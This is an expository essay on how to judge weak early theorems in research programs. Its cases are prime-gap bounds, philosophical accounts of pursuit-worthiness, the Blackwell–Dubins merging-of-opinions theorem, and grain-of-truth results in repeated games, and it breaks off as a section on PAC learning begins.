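# How to judge a weak first theorem in a young research program

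## How a theorem can be weak and what it means for research to have promise

A new research program in mathematics or theoretical computer science often begins with a theorem that is correct but falls far short of the goal. The theorem may cover only a toy version of the problem, rest on an assumption that real cases violate, or contain a constant too large for practical use. Researchers then have to decide whether to work for years on improving it, and funders whether to pay for that work, with little evidence besides the theorem. Some first theorems of this kind grew into large fields, and others have progressed little. The same decision now comes up in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Several alignment agendas, meaning research programs with a stated goal and a plan for reaching it, have early theorems of this kind.

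### Guarantees and the ways they fall short

A guarantee is what a theorem establishes about a method or an agent, given the theorem's assumptions. Take a coin that lands heads with unknown probability $p$, and estimate $p$ by the share of heads in $n$ tosses. By the law of large numbers, the estimate converges to $p$ as $n$ grows. That is an asymptotic guarantee: it concerns what happens eventually, and someone who has tossed the coin a thousand times learns nothing from it about how good the estimate is now. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, is a finite-sample bound, which names an amount of data that is enough for a given accuracy:

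$$P(|\text{estimate} - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

18,445 tosses are enough to estimate $p$ to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. With only 1,000 tosses, the same formula gives an upper bound of 1.64 on the probability of a larger error. No probability exceeds 1, so this guarantee is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules out nothing of interest.

A weak theorem is one whose guarantee falls well short of what the program needs. The common ways of falling short are these:

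- The guarantee holds only in the limit, like the law of large numbers.
- The theorem establishes that something exists and gives no method for finding it. A short argument proves that the first player in the board game Hex can always force a win, and it contains no hint of the winning moves.
- The theorem needs a strong assumption. A learner will find the coin's bias, provided that the true bias is on its list of candidates.
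- The class of cases is narrow. Fermat's surviving proof of his last theorem deals only with fourth powers.
- The guarantee is average-case only. The simplest version of the sorting method quicksort is fast on a randomly shuffled list and very slow on a list that is already in order.
- A constant is loose. Yitang Zhang's theorem on prime numbers, described below, has 70 million where mathematicians hope to put 2.
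- The agent is idealised. Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor learns any computable pattern, but no computer can run it.

A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, whereas an average-case guarantee holds on average over a stated distribution of inputs. An average-case guarantee can mislead when the inputs that arise in practice follow a different distribution. For example, people often sort lists that are already nearly in order, so the average running time over random shuffles is a poor guide to the practical speed of a version of quicksort that is slow on such lists.

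Learning theory often relies on realizability, the strong assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Game theorists speak of a "grain of truth". Without it, a learner can settle on a false hypothesis even with plenty of data. Suppose a Bayesian learner, which gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it on the evidence, considers only coins with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of heads, and the real chance is 0.6. After enough tosses, the learner becomes almost certain that the coin is fair.

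For agents that act as well as estimate, theorists usually measure performance by regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with a stated ideal strategy. If one slot machine pays a dollar 60% of the time and another 50%, a learner that alternates between them for 1,000 rounds has an expected regret of $50 against the strategy of always playing the better machine. A good theorem guarantees that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The theorem's choice of ideal strategy is worth checking, since low regret against a poor one is easy to achieve.

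Three more terms describe what can happen after a weak theorem is proved. Amplification is a general method that turns a weak guarantee into a strong one. For example, one run of the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, but the chance that a composite number passes twenty runs with independent random choices is below one in a trillion. A lower bound is a proof that every method of a given kind needs at least a stated amount of some resource. For example, any method that sorts $n$ items by comparing pairs needs at least $\log_2(n!)$ comparisons in the worst case. A barrier is a proof that a whole family of techniques cannot reach the program's goal.

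### A weak constant: gaps between primes

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Before 2013, nobody could prove this with any fixed number in place of 2. Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had shown in 2005 that some gaps are tiny compared with the average gap, but the average gap grows without limit. Zhang then proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes lie less than 70 million apart. The theorem is weak because 70 million is much larger than 2. It is also weak because, as MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* points out, a bound of this type implies that at least one even gap below it occurs infinitely often but doesn't identify which.

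The number comes out of a scheme that Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım devised. Fix a list of $k$ offsets $h_1 < \dots < h_k$. The list has to be admissible, which means that for every prime $p$ the offsets miss at least one remainder on division by $p$. The list (0, 2, 4) fails, because one of $n$, $n+2$ and $n+4$ is always a multiple of 3; (0, 2, 6) passes. Now give every $n$ between $x$ and $2x$ a non-negative weight $w(n)$, chosen to be large where the numbers $n+h_i$ look likely to be prime, and try to prove that

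$$\sum_{x \le n \le 2x} w(n)\,\bigl(\#\{i : n+h_i \text{ is prime}\} - 1\bigr) > 0.$$

If the sum is positive, some $n$ contributes a positive term, and for that $n$ at least two of the numbers $n+h_i$ are prime. These primes differ by at most $h_k - h_1$. Proving the inequality for arbitrarily large $x$ gives infinitely many such pairs, so the shorter the list for which the proof works, the smaller the bound on the gap.

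Zhang's list had 3.5 million offsets. Polymath8, an online collaboration of mathematicians, reworked Zhang's techniques and had lowered the bound to 4,680 by the end of the first phase of its project, *Bounded gaps between primes*. James Maynard and Terence Tao then independently found a better family of weights, with which Maynard lowered the bound to 600. Thomas (2013) reported that figure in *From 70 million to just 600* before the end of November 2013. Polymath8's second phase lowered the bound to 246 in 2014.

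With Maynard's weights, the result depends on one quantity, $M_k$, which is the largest value of a certain ratio of integrals and grows roughly like $\log k$. The method gives two primes among the $k$ numbers whenever $M_k > 2/\theta$, where $\theta$ measures how far mathematicians can prove that primes spread evenly among arithmetic progressions (sequences with a constant step, such as 3, 10, 17, 24). The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem of the 1960s allows $\theta$ up to 1/2, so the threshold is 4. Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, obtains lower bounds of 3.990 for $M_{53}$ and 4.007 for $M_{54}$, so 54 offsets are enough even without the further trick the collaboration used to reach 50.

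The record of 246 then stood for twelve years, until the end of August 2026. MathWorld lists five new bounds from that time, dated within five days of one another. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, combined the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem with newer estimates in Zhang's style to prove a bound of 240. This was the smallest possible improvement, one offset fewer, and Stadlmann offered it as a proof of concept that could be improved with more computing power. Charton, Hong and colleagues built on that work in *A new bound for small gaps between primes* and reached 212. The lowest published bound is 186, in OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes*, with a proof by the model GPT-6 Astra. The proof makes fuller use of how the steps of the progressions factorise, so the method can handle a wider range of weights.

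| Year | Bound | Offsets | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 70,000,000 | 3,500,000 | Zhang's estimates of how evenly primes spread |
| 2013 | 4,680 | 632 | Sharper versions of Zhang's estimates |
| 2013 | 600 | 105 | Maynard's weights |
| 2014 | 246 | 50 | A larger range for the weights, heavy computation |
| 2026 | 240 | 49 | Old and new estimates combined |
| 2026 | 186 | 40 | Better use of factorisations |
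| Conditional | 12 | 5 | Elliott–Halberstam conjecture |
| Conditional | 6 | 3 | Generalized form of that conjecture |
| Goal | 2 | 2 | Beyond these methods |

The last three rows show the limits of the method. The Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, an unproved strengthening of Bombieri–Vinogradov, would allow $\theta$ to be arbitrarily close to 1. The threshold would then drop to 2, which $M_5$ just exceeds at about 2.007, and the list (0, 2, 6, 8, 12) would give a bound of 12. A generalized form of the conjecture would need only three offsets and give a bound of 6. Twin primes require the list (0, 2), but $M_2$ is only about 1.386, which is below the threshold of 2.

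That shortfall comes from what number theorists call the parity barrier. A sieve, the kind of method used here, relies on counts of how many candidates each small number divides. Atle Selberg observed that these counts are almost exactly the same for integers with an even number of prime factors as for those with an odd number. A prime has one prime factor, so the counts alone cannot establish that the survivors of a sieve include primes and not just products of two primes. Zhang's scheme gets round this by looking for two primes somewhere in a longer list, but in a list of two, both numbers would have to be prime. Broughan's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* quotes the number theorist Andrew Granville, who put the limit of the existing techniques at 12, "or arguably 6". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 does not help directly either, since even the generalized hypothesis gives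 only $\theta = 1/2$, which Bombieri–Vinogradov already supplied on average.

Su Weijie, the statistician who ran the model at OpenAI, told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the last step from 188 to 186 took the most work, that the result is no great mathematical breakthrough, and that Zhang's proof that any bound exists matters far more than the figure of 70 million. That seems right, and it makes the size of a constant an unreliable guide to a method's promise. Someone who dismissed Zhang's method in 2013 because of the 70 million would have missed a fall in the bound by a factor of more than 280,000 in about a year. It would have been a worse mistake to extrapolate that fall to 2, because specialists had known about the parity barrier for decades.

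### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

After referees had confirmed Zhang's proof, other mathematicians still had to judge whether the method deserved their time. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan argued in 1977 that this is a separate kind of judgement with its own rules. Accepting a theory means treating it as true on the basis of evidence, while pursuing it means working on it by stating it more exactly, applying it to new cases and drawing out testable consequences. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, add that pursuit allows forms of reasoning, such as loose analogy and rules of thumb, that would be suspect as grounds for acceptance. Two rival, unproven ideas can also both deserve work, even if at most one of them is true.

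Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, illustrates the distinction with stomach ulcers. In 1980 doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers. Treatments based on the acid theory worked reasonably well, and an influential 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren still pursued a bacterial theory, and eventually won a Nobel Prize for it. Accepting that theory on the evidence of 1980 would have been a mistake, but Fleisher argues that pursuing it was rational by the standards of good inquiry, not just as a practical gamble.

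Theorems fit this scheme a little awkwardly, because a proof settles whether to accept the theorem but not whether the approach behind it will reach the program's goal. One weak theorem is little evidence that the approach will succeed, so a decision to join the program at this stage is almost entirely a decision about pursuit.

Fleisher calls the kind of reason that promise provides "inquisitive". Such a reason is epistemic, because it concerns the success of inquiry, but it is not evidence, because it need not make the theory any more likely to be true. Testability is the clearest example. Most testable theories are false, so learning that a theory is testable barely raises its probability. Testability is still a strong reason to work on the theory, since researchers will learn something from the test whatever the result. For a weak theorem, the nearest equivalent is probably a next step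 that somebody could either prove or refute in a reasonable time. On Fleisher's view, such a step is a good reason to work on the program, but not a reason to expect the program to succeed.

### What promise might consist in

Laudan judged a theory's promise by the rate at which it solves problems. Prime gaps are a difficult case for this measure, because the rate looked superb in the summer of 2014 but the next improvement took twelve years. In 1992 Laurie Anne Whitt proposed a broader set of "indices of theory promise", which Duerr and Fischer summarise as empirical fertility and conceptual viability. One of Whitt's indices is the quality of the analogy behind a theory, as when physicists treat the atoms of a gas like colliding billiard balls. According to Fleisher, Whitt's tests for a good analogy are that researchers understand the familiar domain well and have solid evidence about it,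 that the mapping onto the new domain is precise enough to yield predictions, and that the analogy is open-ended, with features nobody has yet carried over. Empirical fertility has no obvious counterpart in pure theory, but the tests for analogies transfer quite easily, because theorists often borrow a structure from a field where it already works.

Chris Haufe's book *Fruitfulness* (2024) starts from a puzzle in Thomas Kuhn's work about why anyone should switch from an established way of doing science that has solved many problems to a new one that has solved few. Kuhn at first appealed to faith. According to Schindler and Duerr (2025), in *Chris Haufe's Fruitfulness*, Haufe answers that a promising early result displays a way of setting up problems that scientists can then impose on other problems. The result thereby defines a "family of solvable problems". Haufe's examples include results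 from seventeenth-century mathematics that able mathematicians took up and extended, even though the results were limited and remained poorly justified until the calculus arrived. For Haufe, full fruitfulness is the "unexpected production of multiple families of solvable problems".

Zhang's theorem fits this account well. The proof had separate parts, and Lewulis sorts the later improvements by part: stronger estimates of how primes are distributed, arithmetic tricks that enlarge the range of the weights, changes to the basic scheme, and better solutions of the optimisation problem at the end. A specialist could work on each of these. Maynard also used his weights to prove an unexpected family of results, showing that for any whole number m there is a fixed length such that infinitely many intervals of that length contain m primes.

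Schindler and Duerr are not persuaded, mainly because Haufe says little about what a scientific problem is and less about what makes one solvable. The case of the primes supports their complaint. Lowering Zhang's bound of 70 million is a family of problems that stops at 6, though it looks as if it should continue down to 2. Studying how Zhang had set the problem up would not reveal this limit; it took a separate argument about what sieves can detect. An account of promise that leaves solvability unexplained does not help researchers see such a limit. Haufe also holds that practitioners can judge "more or less instantaneously" whether an analogy is apt, and that its validity is largely a matter of agreement among them. This seems a weak basis for anyone deciding from outside, because communities of researchers do agree on things that later fail.

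The other objection is to Haufe's claim, made against Kuhn, that problems already solved do not help with the puzzle of promise. Schindler and Duerr argue that this conflates two claims. If Haufe means that solved problems are not the complete answer, the claim is trivial. If he means that they give no support to hopes for the future, it is plainly wrong, because early successes give researchers an inductive reason to expect more. Schindler and Duerr have the stronger argument, although past success supports such hopes only to the extent that the next problem resembles the last. When the bound fell from 4,680 to 600, researchers had fair reason to expect something like 246 but almost none to expect 2.

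Duerr's own account, written with Fischer, treats pursuit as an investment. The idea goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, who complained that hypotheses are plentiful while testing each one takes time, energy and money. One estimates the value of a project's possible outcomes, the likelihood of achieving them and the effort required, and then compares projects on the balance. Duerr and Fischer measure the benefits and costs in theoretical virtues that the idea may come to have, such as empirical adequacy, explanatory power and coherence. Scientifically competent assessors do the weighing, and their ranking of the virtues has to match their judgements about other, clearer cases. This forces assessors to estimate value, likelihood and effort separately, which enthusiasts tend not to do. But it leaves the likelihood to expert judgement, and likelihood is hard to judge from a weak first theorem.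 Only the history of actual programs can show whether any of the proposed indices improves on a guess.

Whether a research program is worth investing in also depends on the investor's goals. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, reduce the notions of promise to one pattern: it is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if doing so serves a set of goals Z. In 2014 a mathematician who wanted to know how primes are distributed had good reason to take up Zhang's and Maynard's methods, while one who cared only about the twin prime conjecture had reason to look for a method that could get past the parity problem. Individuals and institutions can differ in the same way. Šešelja and colleagues imagine a research centre choosing among theories, where one of the most promising would use up the entire budget. The centre may do better to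 fund two others together, even if one of them is less promising than the theory it turns down.

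## Merging of opinions and when two Bayesians come to agree

Suppose two people disagree about what will happen, watch the same events, and both update by Bayes's rule. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under one condition, their opinions must merge. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarized the theorem as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". The theorem is much more general than the law of large numbers, because the observations may depend on one another in any way. But it is weak, because it doesn't indicate how much data is "enough", and "not too opinionated" stands for an assumption that is very hard to check.

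### The theorem and why it holds

Two forecasters watch an endless sequence of observations $x_1, x_2, \dots$ The first has probabilities $P$ and the second has probabilities $Q$, and each covers every event that the sequence could settle, from "the seventh toss is heads" to "half of all tosses are heads in the long run". $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, written $Q \ll P$, if every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. This means the first forecaster rules out nothing that the second considers possible.

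Total variation measures how far apart they are. It is the largest gap between their probabilities for any single event, given what both have seen so far:

$$d_n = \sup_E \,\bigl|P(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\bigr|$$

A distance of 0 means that they agree about everything, and a distance of 1 means that one of them is certain of something the other thinks impossible. Blackwell and Dubins proved that if $Q \ll P$, then $d_n \to 0$ with probability 1 according to $Q$. This agreement is demanding because the event $E$ can concern the infinitely distant future. If $Q$ is the true process instead of a second forecaster's beliefs, the theorem guarantees that $P$'s forecasts eventually become accurate, which is why some alignment researchers hope to use it to predict what an AI system will output.

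The proof, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out in full, follows the likelihood ratio

$$Z_n = \frac{Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}.$$

According to $P$, this ratio behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game: its expected next value is always its present value. Such a process, a martingale, has to settle down if it can't go below zero. Absolute continuity ensures that the limit $Z_\infty$ contains everything there is to know about how $Q$ differs from $P$, and some algebra then gives

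$$d_n = \frac{E_P\bigl[\,|Z_\infty - Z_n| \;\big|\; x_1,\dots,x_n\bigr]}{2 Z_n}.$$

As data accumulate, $Z_n$ approaches $Z_\infty$ and the numerator goes to zero. The denominator tends to a limit that is positive with probability 1 under $Q$. Roughly, once the evidence has stopped shifting the odds between the two forecasters, neither expects future evidence to shift them much, which is possible only if their forecasts are nearly the same.

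### No rate, and no way to check the assumption

In simple cases the distance shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is already slow. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins with two forecasters, one who expects mostly tails and one who expects mostly heads, and drew each coin's bias from the first forecaster's prior. The average distance between the forecasters was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000.

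Far slower cases are easy to construct. Suppose each measurement has normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. One forecaster believes that the true mean is always 0, and the other believes that the mean of the $m$-th measurement is $m^{-0.51}$, which shrinks toward 0. Shizuo Kakutani's 1948 theorem implies that such forecasters satisfy absolute continuity exactly when the squared differences between their means have a finite sum. The sum is finite here, so the two opinions merge. But by QuantEcon's formula for this kind of example, the distance is still 0.998 after a million measurements and falls to 0.38 only after about $10^{85}$.

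If the exponent is 0.5 instead of 0.51, the sum is infinite and the distance stays at exactly 1 forever. A million measurements would barely help anyone tell the two cases apart. For forecasters of this kind, absolute continuity depends only on the infinite tail of their forecasts, so no finite record can confirm or refute it. When $Q$ is nature, nobody can compare the tails. A careful forecaster can give every finite history a positive probability, but that does not guarantee absolute continuity.

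### A fair coin and an open mind

Suppose a learner who knows nothing about a coin spreads probability uniformly over all biases between 0 and 1, while a second forecaster is certain, correctly, that the coin is fair. After $n$ tosses with $k$ heads, the learner's probability of heads on the next toss is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. By the law of large numbers this tends to 1/2, so the two forecasts for the next toss converge.

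The second forecaster gives probability 1 to the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly 1/2, while the learner gives it probability 0 because a uniform distribution gives no weight to any single point. So absolute continuity fails. No finite amount of data can raise a probability from zero, so $d_n = 1$ at every step.

The forecasters also disagree about finite numbers of tosses. If 50 of the first 100 tosses were heads, both give exactly 1/2 for heads on the next toss. But they disagree about the probability that the share of heads over the next million tosses will be within 0.1 percentage points of one half. The second forecaster says about 95%, while the learner says about 1.6%, because the learner still thinks the bias could easily be 0.47 or 0.54.

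QuantEcon points out that for independent, identically distributed observations, the assumption holds only if the prior puts positive weight on the exact truth. A learner who gave even a one-in-a-million prior probability to the coin being exactly fair would come to agree with the second forecaster. It seems odd that merging depends on this weight, given how well the learner without it predicts the next toss.

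In 1994 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer distinguished strong merging, which Blackwell and Dubins had proved, from weak merging, which requires only that forecasts converge over every fixed number of future steps, such as the next ten or the next thousand. The learner with the uniform prior and the forecaster in the measurement example with exponent 0.5 both merge weakly with the truth but not strongly. Weak merging is usually enough for anyone who discounts the distant future. Later authors relaxed the requirement further, allowing forecasts to go wrong at some steps as long as those steps become vanishingly rare.

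### A bound on total error

A stronger assumption gives a much more useful result, and the proof is very short. Suppose the learner's prior gives weight $w$ to the true process $Q$ and spreads the rest over rivals. Then the learner's overall distribution $P$ gives every history at least $w$ times its probability under $Q$, so $Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)/P(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ never exceeds $1/w$.

Measure the error at step $t$ by relative entropy, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the next observation and the learner's probability for it:

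$$D_t = E_Q\left[\ln \frac{Q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}\right]$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only if the learner's forecast is correct. For scale, forecasting heads at 65% for a fair coin is an error of about 0.05. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithms add up:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_t = E_Q\left[\ln \frac{Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}\right] \le \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

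If the prior puts a weight of 1/1000 on the truth, the total expected error over all time is at most $\ln 1000$, about 6.9. At most 138 steps can therefore have an expected error above 0.05, since $\ln 1000/0.05 \approx 138.2$. Reducing the weight to one in a million only doubles the limit, to 276 steps.

This bound gives an explicit number, which Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not, but it limits only how many bad steps there are, not when they occur. If a rival hypothesis agrees with the truth for the first billion steps, the learner cannot discount it before then, and may make its errors after a billion good forecasts. The bound also holds only if the prior gives the truth positive weight, which is the simplest form of realizability.

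### Statisticians' rates

Most statistical models have continuous parameters, so no sensible prior puts positive weight on the exact truth. The argument above survives if the prior puts enough weight near it. For independent observations, let $w_\varepsilon$ be the prior weight of all hypotheses whose error per step is at most $\varepsilon$. Then the total expected error after $n$ steps is at most

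$$n\varepsilon + \ln\frac{1}{w_\varepsilon}$$

for any choice of $\varepsilon$. For the uniform prior and the fair coin, the best choice gives a bound of roughly $\tfrac12\ln n + \tfrac12$, or about 7.4 after a million tosses. The actual total is about 6.2. So the learner who violates the assumption of Blackwell and Dubins has a smaller total error over a million tosses than the 6.9 guaranteed to one who gives the truth a weight of 1/1000.

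Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that the posterior, the learner's updated distribution, concentrates on the true parameter for almost every parameter value, where "almost every" means all but a set to which the prior gives probability zero. The exceptions rarely matter in a problem with a few parameters, but Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that they can matter a great deal when the unknown is infinite-dimensional. Their example was the standard task of estimating the centre of a set of measurements when the shape of the error distribution is also unknown. With a popular prior on that shape, the posterior could settle on the wrong centre, even though the prior did not exclude the right one.

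This could have ended the program, since it refuted the comfortable idea that an open-minded prior is always safe. Instead it made statisticians state what a prior needs. Lorraine Schwartz had already given a condition in 1965: positive prior weight on every neighbourhood of the truth, measured by relative entropy, together with the existence of tests that can tell the truth from distant alternatives. In 2000 Subhashis Ghosal, Jayanta Ghosh and Aad van der Vaart turned conditions of this type into rates. In outline, the posterior closes in on the truth at rate $\varepsilon_n$ if two things hold:

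- the prior gives the immediate neighbourhood of the truth a weight of at least about $e^{-n\varepsilon_n^2}$;
- about $e^{n\varepsilon_n^2}$ balls of radius $\varepsilon_n$ are enough to cover the model, apart from a part with negligible prior weight.

For a probability density with two derivatives, well-chosen priors achieve a rate of about $n^{-2/5}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for a model with a fixed number of parameters. A tenfold gain in accuracy therefore takes about 316 times as much data instead of 100 times. The statistician still has to assume that the truth is smooth, but can verify by calculation that a given prior meets the conditions for smooth truths. Nobody can verify absolute continuity with respect to an unknown process in this way. This theory owes at least as much to Doob and Schwartz as to Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem.

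### Players who learn about each other

The merging theorem's largest direct influence was on game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Economists had long wanted to explain why people would arrive at one. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who play the same game repeatedly. Each has beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes's rule and always plays a best response to them. If the actual course of play is absolutely continuous with respect to everyone's beliefs, then by the merging theorem everyone learns to predict it. Best responses to nearly correct predictions are nearly an equilibrium, so play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The players need not know one another's payoffs or even believe that the others are rational.

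The phrase "grain of truth" comes from this work. It is enough that each player gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. A simple case is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any one round but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the players consider only strategies of cooperating until round $t$ or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defecting forever. A player who expects the opponent to defect at some round may do best to defect one round earlier, which is also a strategy of this form. Best responses stay inside the set, so each player's beliefs can contain a grain of truth.

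In most games this is much harder to arrange. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found a conflict between predicting well and playing well. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player gives positive probability to every strategy that a computer program can carry out. Then the first player's best response cannot be one of these strategies. If it were a deterministic one, another program could work out the first player's next move and always do the opposite. The first player gives that program positive probability, and would learn to predict it if the opponent used it. But a player who can predict the opponent and still loses every round is not playing a best response. Randomising does not help, because if a randomised strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic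 strategy it mixes.

So no computer program can carry out the best response to these beliefs. Each player ends up using a strategy that the other was certain would never occur, so their beliefs no longer contain a grain of truth. The working paper, Nachbar (1996), extends the argument to any set of strategies that does not implicitly build in the equilibrium it is supposed to explain. The theorem covers every game without a weakly dominant strategy if the players are impatient enough. It also covers games such as Matching Pennies and rock-paper-scissors, however patient the players are. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) proves a more general version.

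Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is still true, but Nachbar's result shows that open-mindedness alone cannot justify the theorem's assumption. Nachbar claims only that a theory based on caution and optimisation cannot rule out a failure to learn, not that learning will fail or is likely to.

### The grain of truth problem

The remaining task was to find a rich set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that same set. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, observes that Nachbar's argument depends on an "evil twin", an opponent who counters every move whether or not this is in the opponent's own interest. Players do not need to predict such a twin if they only have to learn about opponents who are themselves optimising. This weaker requirement makes Bayesian learning possible in many coordination games, where both sides gain by matching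 each other. Learning remains a problem in Matching Pennies, because countering every move there is in the opponent's interest.

The other way is to give the players more computing power. The obstacle resembles the paradox of a program that predicts its own output and then gives a different one. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even when the program itself consults the oracle. It avoids the paradox by answering at random in borderline cases. For example, a program might use the oracle to predict which of two outputs it is more likely to give, and then give the other. The oracle gives each answer half the time, so the program gives each output half the time. Since the two outputs are equally likely, the oracle's answers are consistent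 with what the program does.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use this device to build a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs over the set. Their players therefore meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, and play converges to an approximate equilibrium. A further result covers players who don't know what game they are in, provided they explore enough. Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule out this set because some of its randomised strategies have no deterministic counterpart in it. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the first non-trivial set of this kind came 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper.

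The guarantee has two serious limits. All players have to consult the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. The strategies are also only limit-computable, so a program can approximate them ever more closely but cannot determine how close it is. The guarantee is therefore asymptotic in both the number of rounds played and the computation behind each move.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build on the same oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so two copies of one system may cooperate where standard theory predicts they will defect. The agents provably converge to play that is optimal given their own beliefs about how similar the others are, but these beliefs can be wrong.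 *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) applies Kalai and Lehrer's reasoning to language models. If models update on their opponents' behaviour as Bayesians and eventually learn to respond optimally, then under further conditions their play approaches equilibrium without special training. Whether real models meet those conditions is an empirical question.

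Researchers disagree about whether the problem is now solved because they judge by different standards. Wyeth and colleagues present their construction as a full solution. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, write that the problem "remains open despite some recent progress using reflective oracles", and work instead on learners that need only a partly correct description of their environment. It is settled that a rich set of strategies can meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but Kosoy and Pathak want a set that is general and natural, with a learner that belongs to it. Nobody has found such a set for programs that could run without a shared oracle, which is the case that matters for AI systems that have to learn about each other.

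### Does merging make Bayesian opinions objective?

Bayesians have often used merging theorems to answer the complaint that personal probabilities are too subjective for science. They reply that shared evidence will bring people together wherever they start. Clark Glymour objected in 1980 that these theorems show only that Bayesians are certain they will converge on the truth, not that they will. John Earman made a similar point in 1992, calling the results narcissistic because the forecaster's own probabilities make failure negligible.

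An exercise in QuantEcon illustrates the objection. One forecaster is sure that a coin favours tails and spreads probability uniformly over biases below 1/2. The other spreads it uniformly over all biases. The first opinion is absolutely continuous with respect to the second, so the theorem applies, and the first forecaster is certain that the two will come to agree. The second gives agreement a probability of only 1/2. If the coin in fact favours heads, the distance between their opinions rises from 1/2 to 1 as they share more evidence, even though both apply Bayes's rule correctly.

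Glymour and Earman seem right that merging cannot certify anyone's prior. The theorem supports the more modest claim that if two people each give positive probability to everything the other thinks possible, their remaining differences are temporary. That reduces the subjective part of Bayesianism to a judgement about what is possible, although the coin with the uniform prior shows that this judgement includes some very fine distinctions.

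Even the modest claim needs the extra premise that probabilities add up over infinitely many exclusive events. Leonard Savage's axioms, the usual foundation for personal probability, require this only for finitely many. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that without this premise the theorem fails for some opinions, so two people can satisfy every axiom, start with compatible views and still disagree for ever. They also prove that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging.

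Their main result concerns whether a tester can expose a fake expert, a question Blackwell and Dubins did not consider. The tester wants a test that an honest expert will pass with high probability, and a fake tries to pass by choosing at random which opinion to announce. If experts may announce any opinion that Savage's axioms allow, a fake can pass every such test almost as reliably as an honest expert, whatever the data turn out to be. If experts may announce only opinions for which the merging theorem holds, a test exists that no fake can be sure of passing. Roughly, the tester picks a finite history that is very unlikely under the announced opinion, and rejects the expert if it occurs. Pomatto and colleagues thus used the theorem's conclusion in a different field, to separate the cases where such a test exists from those where it doesn't.

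Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, removes the assumption of absolute continuity and replaces probability with betting. Two forecasters announce probabilities for the whole future at every step, and a sceptic bets against each of them at the odds they offer. Vovk gives the sceptic a strategy which guarantees that either the forecasts converge or the sceptic's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit. Whenever the forecasts differ by more than a set amount, the sceptic buys bets from each forecaster on outcomes that the other thinks more likely. If that amount is 0.01 on Vovk's scale, each round of bets multiplies the geometric mean of the sceptic's two fortunes by at least 1/0.99, and 688 rounds multiply it by at least 1,000.

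This partly answers Earman's complaint, because what counts as failure doesn't depend on anyone's own probabilities. Anyone can see that a forecaster who loses a fortune at self-chosen odds has a problem. But a single round of bets can take any number of steps to settle, so 688 rounds don't correspond to any particular length of time. Vovk says a big disadvantage of the result is that it is "merely asymptotic", a fault inherited from the 1962 theorem. Precise versions exist for forecasts one step ahead, and Vovk names the gap between the two kinds of result as a direction for further research.

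## PAC learning and its growth from a few learnable formulas

Machine learning also began with a guarantee in the limit. E. Mark Gold's 1967 definition of learning, like the merging theorem, required eventual success but set no deadline. Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition instead limits both the number of examples and the computing time. At first Valiant could show only that a few simple classes of logical formulas are learnable in this sense. Within about five years, other researchers had added richer classes, worked out which classes can be learned from a finite sample, and found strong evidence that some classes cannot be learned within Valiant's limits.

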